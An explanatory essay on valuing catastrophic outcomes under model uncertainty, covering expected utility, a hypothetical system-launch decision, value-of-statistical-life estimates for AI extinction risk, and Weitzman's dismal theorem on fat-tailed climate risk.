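# How to value catastrophic outcomes that are worse than expected, when the model behind a decision may be wrong

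## What does it mean for an outcome to be worse than expected?

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard method needs a probability and a value for every possible outcome. Both are usually available for everyday decisions. An insurer, for example, has records of house fires and knows what a house costs. Catastrophes are harder to assess because most are rare or have never happened, so there are few records, and the loss may be of a kind that nobody has valued before. The model behind the probabilities may also be wrong, in which case the result can be worse than anything the model allowed for. Economists face this problem in climate policy, physicists in safety reviews of particle accelerators, and AI researchers in deciding whether a new system is safe to release.

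### Expected utility

A decision-maker chooses among actions whose outcomes depend on facts the decision-maker can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. Adding a fresh egg makes a large omelette, adding a rotten egg ruins it, and leaving the egg out makes a small one. The cook needs to know how likely the egg is to be rotten, and how much worse a ruined omelette is than a small one, compared with how much better a large one is.

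Utility is the number that records how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(action) = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Expected utility theory holds that a rational person picks the action for which this sum is highest.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a person's utilities from their choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Someone might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the probability of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure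 trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which is a utility of 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
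- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good.
- Independence: replacing one part of a lottery with something at least as good never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other part is.

Such a person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Continuity is the condition people most often doubt when the stakes are extreme, because it implies that any disaster, however bad, is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is small enough.

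### Bad compared with what

The 0 and the 1 on the holiday scale were arbitrary. Amsterdam could have been 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but both describe the same temperatures. Every such change of scale preserves the ratios between differences. On either version of the holiday scale, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

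A utility of −100 means nothing by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "there is no such thing as the absolute utility of an option", at least without further assumptions. According to its *Notes to Decision Theory*, we would need a reason to treat some particular outcome as the true zero. Without one, we can say how bad a catastrophe is only by measuring how far it lies below one named outcome, relative to the distance between two other named outcomes.

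The scale also applies to only one person. Two people can rank the three cities the same way and accept the same lotteries, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. An organisation that assigns a utility to a disaster that would harm other people is therefore using its own scale, unless it has a separate way to compare its losses with theirs.

### The launch example

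Suppose an organisation has built a new system and has three options. It can Hold, which changes nothing and has a utility of 0. It can run a limited Trial, which has a utility of 2 and is small and easy to stop, so even an unforeseen failure would be no worse than −5. Or it can Launch at full scale. In the organisation's model, Launch has a 0.99 probability of success (utility 10) and a 0.01 probability of a known kind of failure (utility −100).

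In ordinary risk management, the analyst lists the hazards, multiplies the probability of each by its loss, and accepts the action if the expected benefits exceed the expected losses. Launch has an expected benefit of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so its expected utility is 8.9, which is higher than 2 for Trial and 0 for Hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists and policy analysts usually treat catastrophic risks the same way as mundane ones, although critics of climate-economy models have recently argued for something closer to a precautionary principle.

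An outcome can be worse than the expected utility even if the model is right. If the organisation launches and the known failure happens, the result is 108.9 below the expected utility, but a loss with a probability of 1 in 100 does sometimes occur. The troubling outcomes are those worse than any the model included.

### Three ways to be surprised

A listed outcome can be more likely than the model implied. If the true probability of the known failure is p, Launch has an expected utility of 10 − 110p. Launch is better than Trial until p passes about 0.073, and better than Hold until p passes about 0.091. The true probability could therefore be seven times the organisation's estimate and launching would still be the right choice.

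A listed outcome can also be worse than expected. If the probability of failure stays at 0.01 but the loss is L instead of 100, Launch is worth 9.9 − 0.01L. This is better than Trial as long as L is below 790 and better than Hold as long as L is below 990, so there is again a lot of room for error in the estimate of 100.

The last possibility is that the outcome was never on the list. This happened in the safety debate over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, looked through the theoretical papers on black holes that the collider might create and found none that treated them as a hazard. Most of the papers assumed that such black holes would evaporate at once. Then two physicists proposed using accelerators to test whether black holes evaporate at all, and critics began to ask what would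 happen if they did not.

Real accidents do not always fit under one heading. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. A large explosion was on the designers' list of outcomes, so in one sense a listed outcome was worse than thought. But the extra energy came mostly from lithium-7, whose part in the reaction their model had left out. Which heading fits the accident depends on how finely the list divides the possible outcomes.

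The difference matters in practice because the analyst can test a listed outcome by varying its numbers, as above, but has no numbers to vary for an unlisted one. An analyst who never suspects that the list is incomplete cannot take the gap into account. Decision theorists use the term "awareness of unawareness" for knowing that something may be missing without knowing what. This awareness gives the analyst a reason to form some view of how likely and how bad the missing outcome might be, and researchers have proposed several ways of doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that awareness of unawareness may differ only in degree from the vague understanding people have of most outcomes they do list.

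### Chance within a model and doubt about the model

The 0.01 in the launch example describes chance inside the model. Doubt about the model is separate, as a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg helps to show. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is exactly one third, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so many people would rather bet on red. They still know that the probability of drawing black lies within that range.

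Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, names the layers of uncertainty, following the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are fully specified, as in the bet on red. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several sets of probabilities is correct, assuming one of them is, as in the bet on black. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is correct, as it would be if someone drew a green ball from the urn, or no ball at all. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a policy maker who has several climate models and believes every one of them is a simplification. As Formenti reads the distinction, a person facing only ambiguity trusts that more information would eventually single out one of the models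 being considered, while a person worried about misspecification does not.

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) explains a related distinction, common in engineering and computer science, between aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness of the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A self-driving car pushed with the same force will not reach quite the same speed each time, and no practical amount of measurement will remove that aleatoric variation. Uncertainty about whether the car weighs 950 or 1,050 kilograms is epistemic, because weighing the car would resolve it. Model uncertainty is also epistemic, but if a catastrophe has never happened, there may be nothing to measure that would reduce it.

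For very small probabilities, doubt about the model can swamp the model's own figure. Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a risk report gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even if the reported risk were zero, the total would still be one in a million, because only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument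 is sound, would be zero.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, though they allow that physics may do better. They look for errors in the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, a mix-up between imperial and metric units. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. An error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give that argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound. Given such chances of error, some quoted probabilities look strangely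 small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in Oxford in which Mangano, an author of the Large Hadron Collider's black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

A flawed report might overstate a risk just as easily as understate it, and Ord and colleagues agree that this holds in general. When the reported probability is already close to zero, however, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower. Independent arguments for safety also help, because all of them would have to fail together. The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The thousandfold increase in their example depends on a value they chose for illustration, and they say we have very little idea what the value should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

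### The number that decides the launch

The same formula can account for an unlisted catastrophe in the launch example. Suppose the organisation thinks there is one chance in ten that its model of Launch omits something important and, if so, one chance in a hundred that what it omits is a catastrophe. The probability of the catastrophe is then q = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Let U be the catastrophe's disutility, measured as its distance below Hold, and let the payoffs stay as modelled if it does not happen.

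Launch is now worth 0.999 × 8.9 − 0.001 × U, or 8.8911 − 0.001U. That is above Hold's 0 only if U is below about 8,891. Under Trial the same surprise gives −5, so Trial is worth 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 5 = 1.993, and Launch beats it only if U is below about 6,898. With other values of q the thresholds move almost in inverse proportion:

| Probability of the catastrophe (q) | Launch beats Trial if U is below | Launch beats Hold if U is below |
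|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 688 | 881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,898 | 8,891 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68,998 | 88,991 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,899,998 | 8,899,991 |

Utilities only have meaning as comparisons, so a U of 8,891 means that the catastrophe is about 889 times as far below Hold as a successful launch is above it. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, an organisation with this U would be indifferent between holding and a gamble with a 1 in 890 chance of catastrophe and success otherwise. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a larger U and, at q = 0.001, should not launch.

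If U lies between 6,898 and 8,891, Launch is better than Hold but worse than Trial, so an organisation that compared Launch only with Hold would choose wrongly. Trial's value falls only from 2 to 1.993. Trial remains better than Hold for any q below two sevenths, and U doesn't affect that comparison because Trial's loss is capped.

The example assumes that Hold carries no hidden catastrophe. Ord and colleagues address a similar issue when they ask whether their argument would forbid someone from dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out a disastrous result. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. The comparison therefore depends on how much more likely the catastrophe is under Launch than under Hold. If Hold carried the same catastrophe at half the probability, 0.0005, Launch would be better than Hold up to a U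 of about 17,782. The risks are less balanced for a new system that can do things no earlier system could than for a pencil, but the organisation has to argue for that imbalance rather than assume it.

If q is 0.001, Launch is worth about 7.9 when U is 1,000 and about −91 when U is 100,000. The model's estimate is 8.9 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which U is right.

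## How do economists put a number on the loss of everyone?

The launch decision depends on U, the disutility of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill people, economists can estimate U by starting with what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. Governments use such figures when they regulate pollution and road safety, and several economists have extended them to human extinction.

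### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and we would expect one fewer of them to die, so the VSL is $10 million. Nobody in the group has agreed to pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and most people couldn't pay that much.

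Economists estimate the rate by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs, looking at what people spend on smoke detectors or safer cars, or asking people in surveys. According to EPA (2024), the ideal figure would come from the people a policy affects and the type of risk it reduces, but analysts rarely have the time or money for a new study, so they usually borrow existing estimates. Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, defends using willingness to pay when the people protected also bear the cost, because forcing them to buy protection they don't think is worth the price hardly helps them. A risky launch is a harder case because the organisation gets much of the benefit while other people bear the risk.

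With a VSL of $10 million, a person would pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. The sum is large because death would take all of the person's remaining years, perhaps 40 of them.

This calculation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. That can't hold at every level of risk, because at 100% people would have to pay $10 million they don't have. EPA regulations typically reduce risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk spread over ten years is also about 1 in 1,000 a year, so it is near the range regulators deal with, but a 10% or 50% risk is far outside it.

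### From one death to all of them

Economists then value extinction by adding up what each person would pay to avoid the risk. If 340 million Americans would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, together they would pay $34 trillion, slightly more than the country's annual GDP. This means treating a 1% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 1% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is 1% either way, but if 1% of people die, the other 99% can raise the orphans and carry on the work, and after extinction nobody can. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes this assumption and acknowledges that it goes against many people's instincts, which could mean accepting less risk. Martin Weitzman avoided adding up individual values by giving the value of civilisation its own parameter, lambda.

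Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, mention an evolutionary reason for the instinct. A population can have children to replace members who die separately, but it cannot recover if they all die together. There is little direct evidence on how much extra people would pay. EPA's Science Advisory Board agreed that people may value a public risk reduction, which protects everyone, differently from a private one, but found the research too limited to justify adjusting the figures.

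### Jones's estimate for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the VSL to the risk that AI kills everyone. It starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the response to Covid was reasonable, a similar effort to reduce the risk from AI might be too.

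This comparison is only suggestive. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, and 1.3 million Americans died despite the lost output, so the death toll doesn't measure how many deaths that loss prevented. In an earlier model, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

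Jones therefore builds a model of a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety over one period, normally ten years. At the end of the period, everyone either dies or carries on living. Spending on safety lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to consume, and the best amount is the one at which the last dollar of each is worth the same. That condition gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

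Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption is v. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a VSL of $10 million makes v about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

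For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending and that half of it is impossible to remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal spending in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year, and it leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
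|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending just as widely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was small and hard to reduce. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) points out that even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

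These percentages look too high on the paper's own assumptions. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would remove only half of that risk, which is worth about 30% of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return only about 40 cents in benefits. The units appear to be mismatched. The spending continues for ten years, but v is the value of life relative to a single year's consumption, so safety looks ten times as valuable relative to its cost as it should. Measured against a decade's consumption, v would be 18, and the baseline would justify no spending. The simulations use the same formula, so more of them should give zero spending too.

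The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this part of the model, and we can use it to test a budget. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost about $2,900 per American. At $10 million a life, the spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. To do that, it would have to be about two and a half times as effective as in Jones's baseline. This is possible, since the baseline effectiveness is a guess, but the case for spending depends on how much risk the money removes as well as on the value of life.

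### Evidence from asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the risk but doubts the benchmarks. Neither Covid nor ordinary safety regulation involves extinction, so we can't infer from them that people value the loss of everyone as the sum of individual losses. A country that pays for vaccines or safer roads also keeps most of the benefit. If it pays to prevent extinction, it protects every other country too, and those countries have a reason to let it pay rather than contribute themselves.

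Chevalier looks at asteroid defence to see what governments do in such a case. In 2022 NASA's DART mission deflected a harmless asteroid to show that it could be done. Chevalier estimates the annual risk of an asteroid destroying the United States or much of it at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the US programme halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, the programme saves about 4,080 statistical lives for a generously estimated $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million each. Under Jones's method, the value would be $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

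The estimate is rough because it counts a smaller asteroid that hits somewhere in the United States as if it killed the whole population. If we count only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, the figure rises to about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million. Public opposition doesn't seem to explain the gap, since only 9% of adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may really value extinction at less than the sum of individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

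If spending is low because people misjudge probabilities or countries leave the bill to others, it is weak evidence of how bad extinction would be. Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may be right as a standard for what governments should spend, if extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. That standard is the relevant one for an organisation choosing U, while the asteroid budget is better evidence of whether governments will meet it.

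### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, is about whether to use AI at all. In its example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a number Jones made up for illustration. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, while the expected loss is 1% of the value of a year of life, so society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, it is worth about six times as much, roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

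As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and extra years of life matter more. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which Jones measures with a number γ:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is above 1.

Death has a utility of 0, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 33%. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is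 worth five times consumption. Americans have already passed that point, so they should never start.

Stronger curvature also limits the value of infinite growth. If γ is 2 and we set today's consumption at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and would rise only to 7 with infinite consumption. With death valued at 0, a person should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death in exchange for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would close part of the gap without the gamble, and when Jones includes it, the limit falls to 7.1%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and favours values of γ above 1.

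In this second model the risk comes all at once. The highest risks worth accepting are:

| What AI provides | γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate has such a large effect because it gives people more years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's example, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

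Growiec and Prettner find much lower limits. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. Much of the difference from Jones comes from how they set the value of a year of life. Jones chooses ū to make it six times a year's consumption, in line with the VSL. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or about 70 times what Jones assumes. Their 0.28% limit therefore depends on a far higher value of life than the VSL evidence supports.

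### Whose loss counts?

Jones's main spending estimates count only people who are already alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should start by doing the same. They use published risk estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. They think this risk justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now. Many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and a government that acted on this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley would still have governments fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, to the extent that living people are willing to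 pay for them.

The best argument for counting future people is that the time of someone's birth seems no more relevant to the value of their life than the place. Extinction would prevent all future lives, which could far outnumber the eight billion people alive now. Jones gives one future generation twice the weight of the present one, because a newborn has about twice as many years left as the average American. Including that generation triples the loss, so each person should pay $300,000 instead of $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. With 100 such generations, the payment would be about $20 million, more than almost anyone has.

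Equal concern for future people doesn't have to mean unlimited demands, since many ethical theories limit what one group can be forced to sacrifice for another. Such a limit caps how much people must pay but doesn't reduce the loss. The objection is also weaker against a decision not to launch, because not launching usually costs people alive today much less than $20 million each.

Discounting can reduce the weight given to the future, but a lower discount rate can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption and nothing else, the risk Jones would accept falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, a low discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% when γ is 2, because future generations would live longer too.

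Some things people value could outlast humanity, such as other animals, or machines with lives of their own. Jones's models leave them out by setting utility after extinction to zero. Suppose these goods are worth 3 on the scale where life today is worth 6 and infinite consumption 7. If they would survive whatever happens, they add the same value to every outcome, so the acceptable risk stays at 1 in 7. If the catastrophe would destroy them too, the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 10. It rises, to 1 in 4, only if extinction creates something worth 3 that would not otherwise exist. One argument for counting these goods is that an animal's suffering or happiness seems to matter even when no human is there to care about it. The practical objection is that the VSL comes from choices people actually make, and nobody has comparable evidence for the 3.

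For the launch example, suppose that a successful launch is worth $10 billion, so that one unit of utility is $1 billion, and value every life at $10 million:

| Who counts | U | Launch beats Trial if the probability of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 3.4 million | 1 in 493,000 |
| Everyone alive now | 80 million | 1 in 11.6 million |
| Everyone alive and one future generation | 240 million | 1 in 35 million |
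| Everyone alive and 100 future generations | 16 billion | 1 in 2.3 billion |

The organisation estimated the probability at 1 in 1,000, so it should not launch, whichever of these counts it uses. If success were worth $10 trillion, and the other payoffs grew in proportion, each U would be a thousand times smaller. Launching would then be the best choice if only Americans counted, but Trial would be better once everyone else alive was counted too.

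## Can a poorly understood risk of disaster outweigh everything else?

So far, the launch decision has used one probability for the catastrophe and one figure for its disutility, although there is little evidence for either. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that if people have limited data about extreme losses and know no limit to how bad the losses could be, very unlikely outcomes can dominate the expected value in a cost-benefit analysis. He called this result the dismal theorem, and economists still disagree about how far-reaching its implications are.

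### Fat tails

A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) illustrates this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He compares a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has a thin tail, with a Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the temperature. He sets both to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

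| Warming of at least | Fat tail (Pareto) | Thin tail (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 1 in 3 billion |

At 10°C the two differ by a factor of 20,000, but a scientist with evidence only from below 5°C could hardly tell them apart.

In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) write that one practical sign of a fat tail is that new records can beat old ones by a wide margin. Sprinters usually break the 100-metre record by very little, which suggests a thin tail. Hurricane damage seems to have a fatter tail. A normal distribution fitted to US data implies that only one storm in 100 should cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 did.

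### How an unknown spread produces a fat tail

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting climate damage. Growth between the two dates is Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means consumption stays the same and Y = −4.6 means it falls to 1% of today's level.

Marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, is C^(−η), where η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which Jones calls γ. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. Since C = e^Y, marginal utility equals e^(−ηY). Weitzman averages this over all possible futures. Apart from a discount for time, the average is the amount of consumption people would give up today for one more sure unit in the future.

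Suppose first that growth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known spread, or standard deviation, s. Then

expected marginal utility = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

This is finite for any s, but it rises fast with s. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3.

In practice nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a set of beliefs held before seeing the data, and Weitzman uses one proportional to s^(−k). A higher k means that the analyst gives less weight to large spreads. Weitzman chose this form because it does not depend on the units of measurement. The analyst then observes n independent values of growth, whose average squared distance from μ is V. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data gives the updated beliefs:

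p(s | data) ∝ s^(−k) × s^(−n) × exp(−nV / 2s²).

For large s the last factor is close to 1, so the probability falls as s^(−(n+k)). More data or a stronger prior makes it fall faster, but still as a power of s.

To predict future growth, the analyst averages the normal distribution over all values of s, weighted by these beliefs. The result is

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nV)]^(−(n+k)/2).

This is a Student-t distribution with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom (Weitzman writes n + k, but his exponent implies one fewer). With plenty of data, its middle is almost exactly normal, but its tails shrink only as |y|^(−(n+k)), so they are fat even though growth has a thin tail for any given s.

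Expected marginal utility is now the integral of e^(−ηy) × f(y). As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while f(y) shrinks only as a power of |y|. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite for any finite number of observations.

More data do mean that the problem starts only at larger falls in consumption. If μ is 0, η is 2 and the observed spread is small, the product starts to grow again when |y| passes about (n + k)/2. With n + k = 6, consumption would have to fall to 5% of today's level, which is conceivable. With n + k = 50, it would have to fall to about a hundred-billionth of today's level, which nobody could survive.

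The normal distribution is only a convenient example. Weitzman's proof also covers distributions that have a firm lower limit for any given s, because if s is unknown, so is the limit. The utility function can also differ from the one above, as long as relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

### A lowest level of consumption

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest level of consumption, D, which stands for the death of civilisation. He gives D a utility of 0:

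U(C) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1 − η).

He chooses D through lambda (λ), the counterpart for civilisation of the value of a statistical life. Suppose people accept a small probability q of falling to D in return for extra consumption A. They break even if (1 − q) × U(1 + A) = U(1). For small q, this gives A = λq, where λ = U(1)/U′(1). Since U′(1) = 1, λ is simply the utility of today's consumption, measured from a zero at catastrophe. Setting U(1) equal to λ and solving for D gives

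D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)).

If η is 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). Estimates of the value of a single life suggest a λ of about 100, and Weitzman presumes that the figure for civilisation is much higher. The table shows how much depends on it:

| λ | D | Added to expected marginal utility by a 1-in-10,000 chance of D | Share of consumption worth paying to remove that chance | Share worth paying to remove a 1-in-200 chance |
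|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.01 | 1.02 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | about 100 | 9% | 83% |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 10,000 | 50% | 98% |

Marginal utility today is 1. With λ = 100, a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster adds about 1 to expected marginal utility, as much as a future certain to be like today. With λ = 1,000, it adds about 100. The amount people would pay rises more slowly, because they can't pay more than they have.

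The dismal theorem is about what happens as λ grows. For any given n and k,

expected marginal utility → ∞ as λ → ∞.

If λ is instead held fixed as data accumulate, expected marginal utility converges to its true value. The result depends on whether knowledge, measured by n + k, is large relative to λ. For any amount of data, a high enough λ will outweigh it.

Cutting off the tail at some point turns an infinite answer into a finite one, but Weitzman objects that the answer then depends on where the analyst makes the cut. Moving D from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes the disaster's contribution about a hundred times larger, and nobody has data from either level. If the tail is known to be thin, the analyst can move the cut further out and see that the answer barely changes, but there is no such assurance with a fat tail. Only prior knowledge that limits the total damage would remove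 the problem.

### Weitzman's climate figures and later evidence

Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 estimates of climate sensitivity from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This gave about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for the carbon that warming would release from permafrost and soils. Sensitivity is roughly 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of 0.83. Adding an estimated 0.067 to g for the released carbon raises that sensitivity to 11.5°C, and raises a sensitivity of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

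In a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) identifies a flaw in averaging the upper limits from different climate studies. Suppose one study estimates a mean from 10 observations and has an upper limit of 0.70, while another uses 10,000 observations and has an upper limit of 0.02. The average of the limits is 0.36, but pooling all the observations gives 0.02, because the large study contains almost all the information. Averaging the limits would be right only if the climate studies all used the same data.

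Conte and Kelly write that studies of the modern temperature record have since narrowed the range, especially at the top. In 2021 the IPCC put the chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 5°C at 90% or more. Weitzman's figures are therefore out of date as estimates.

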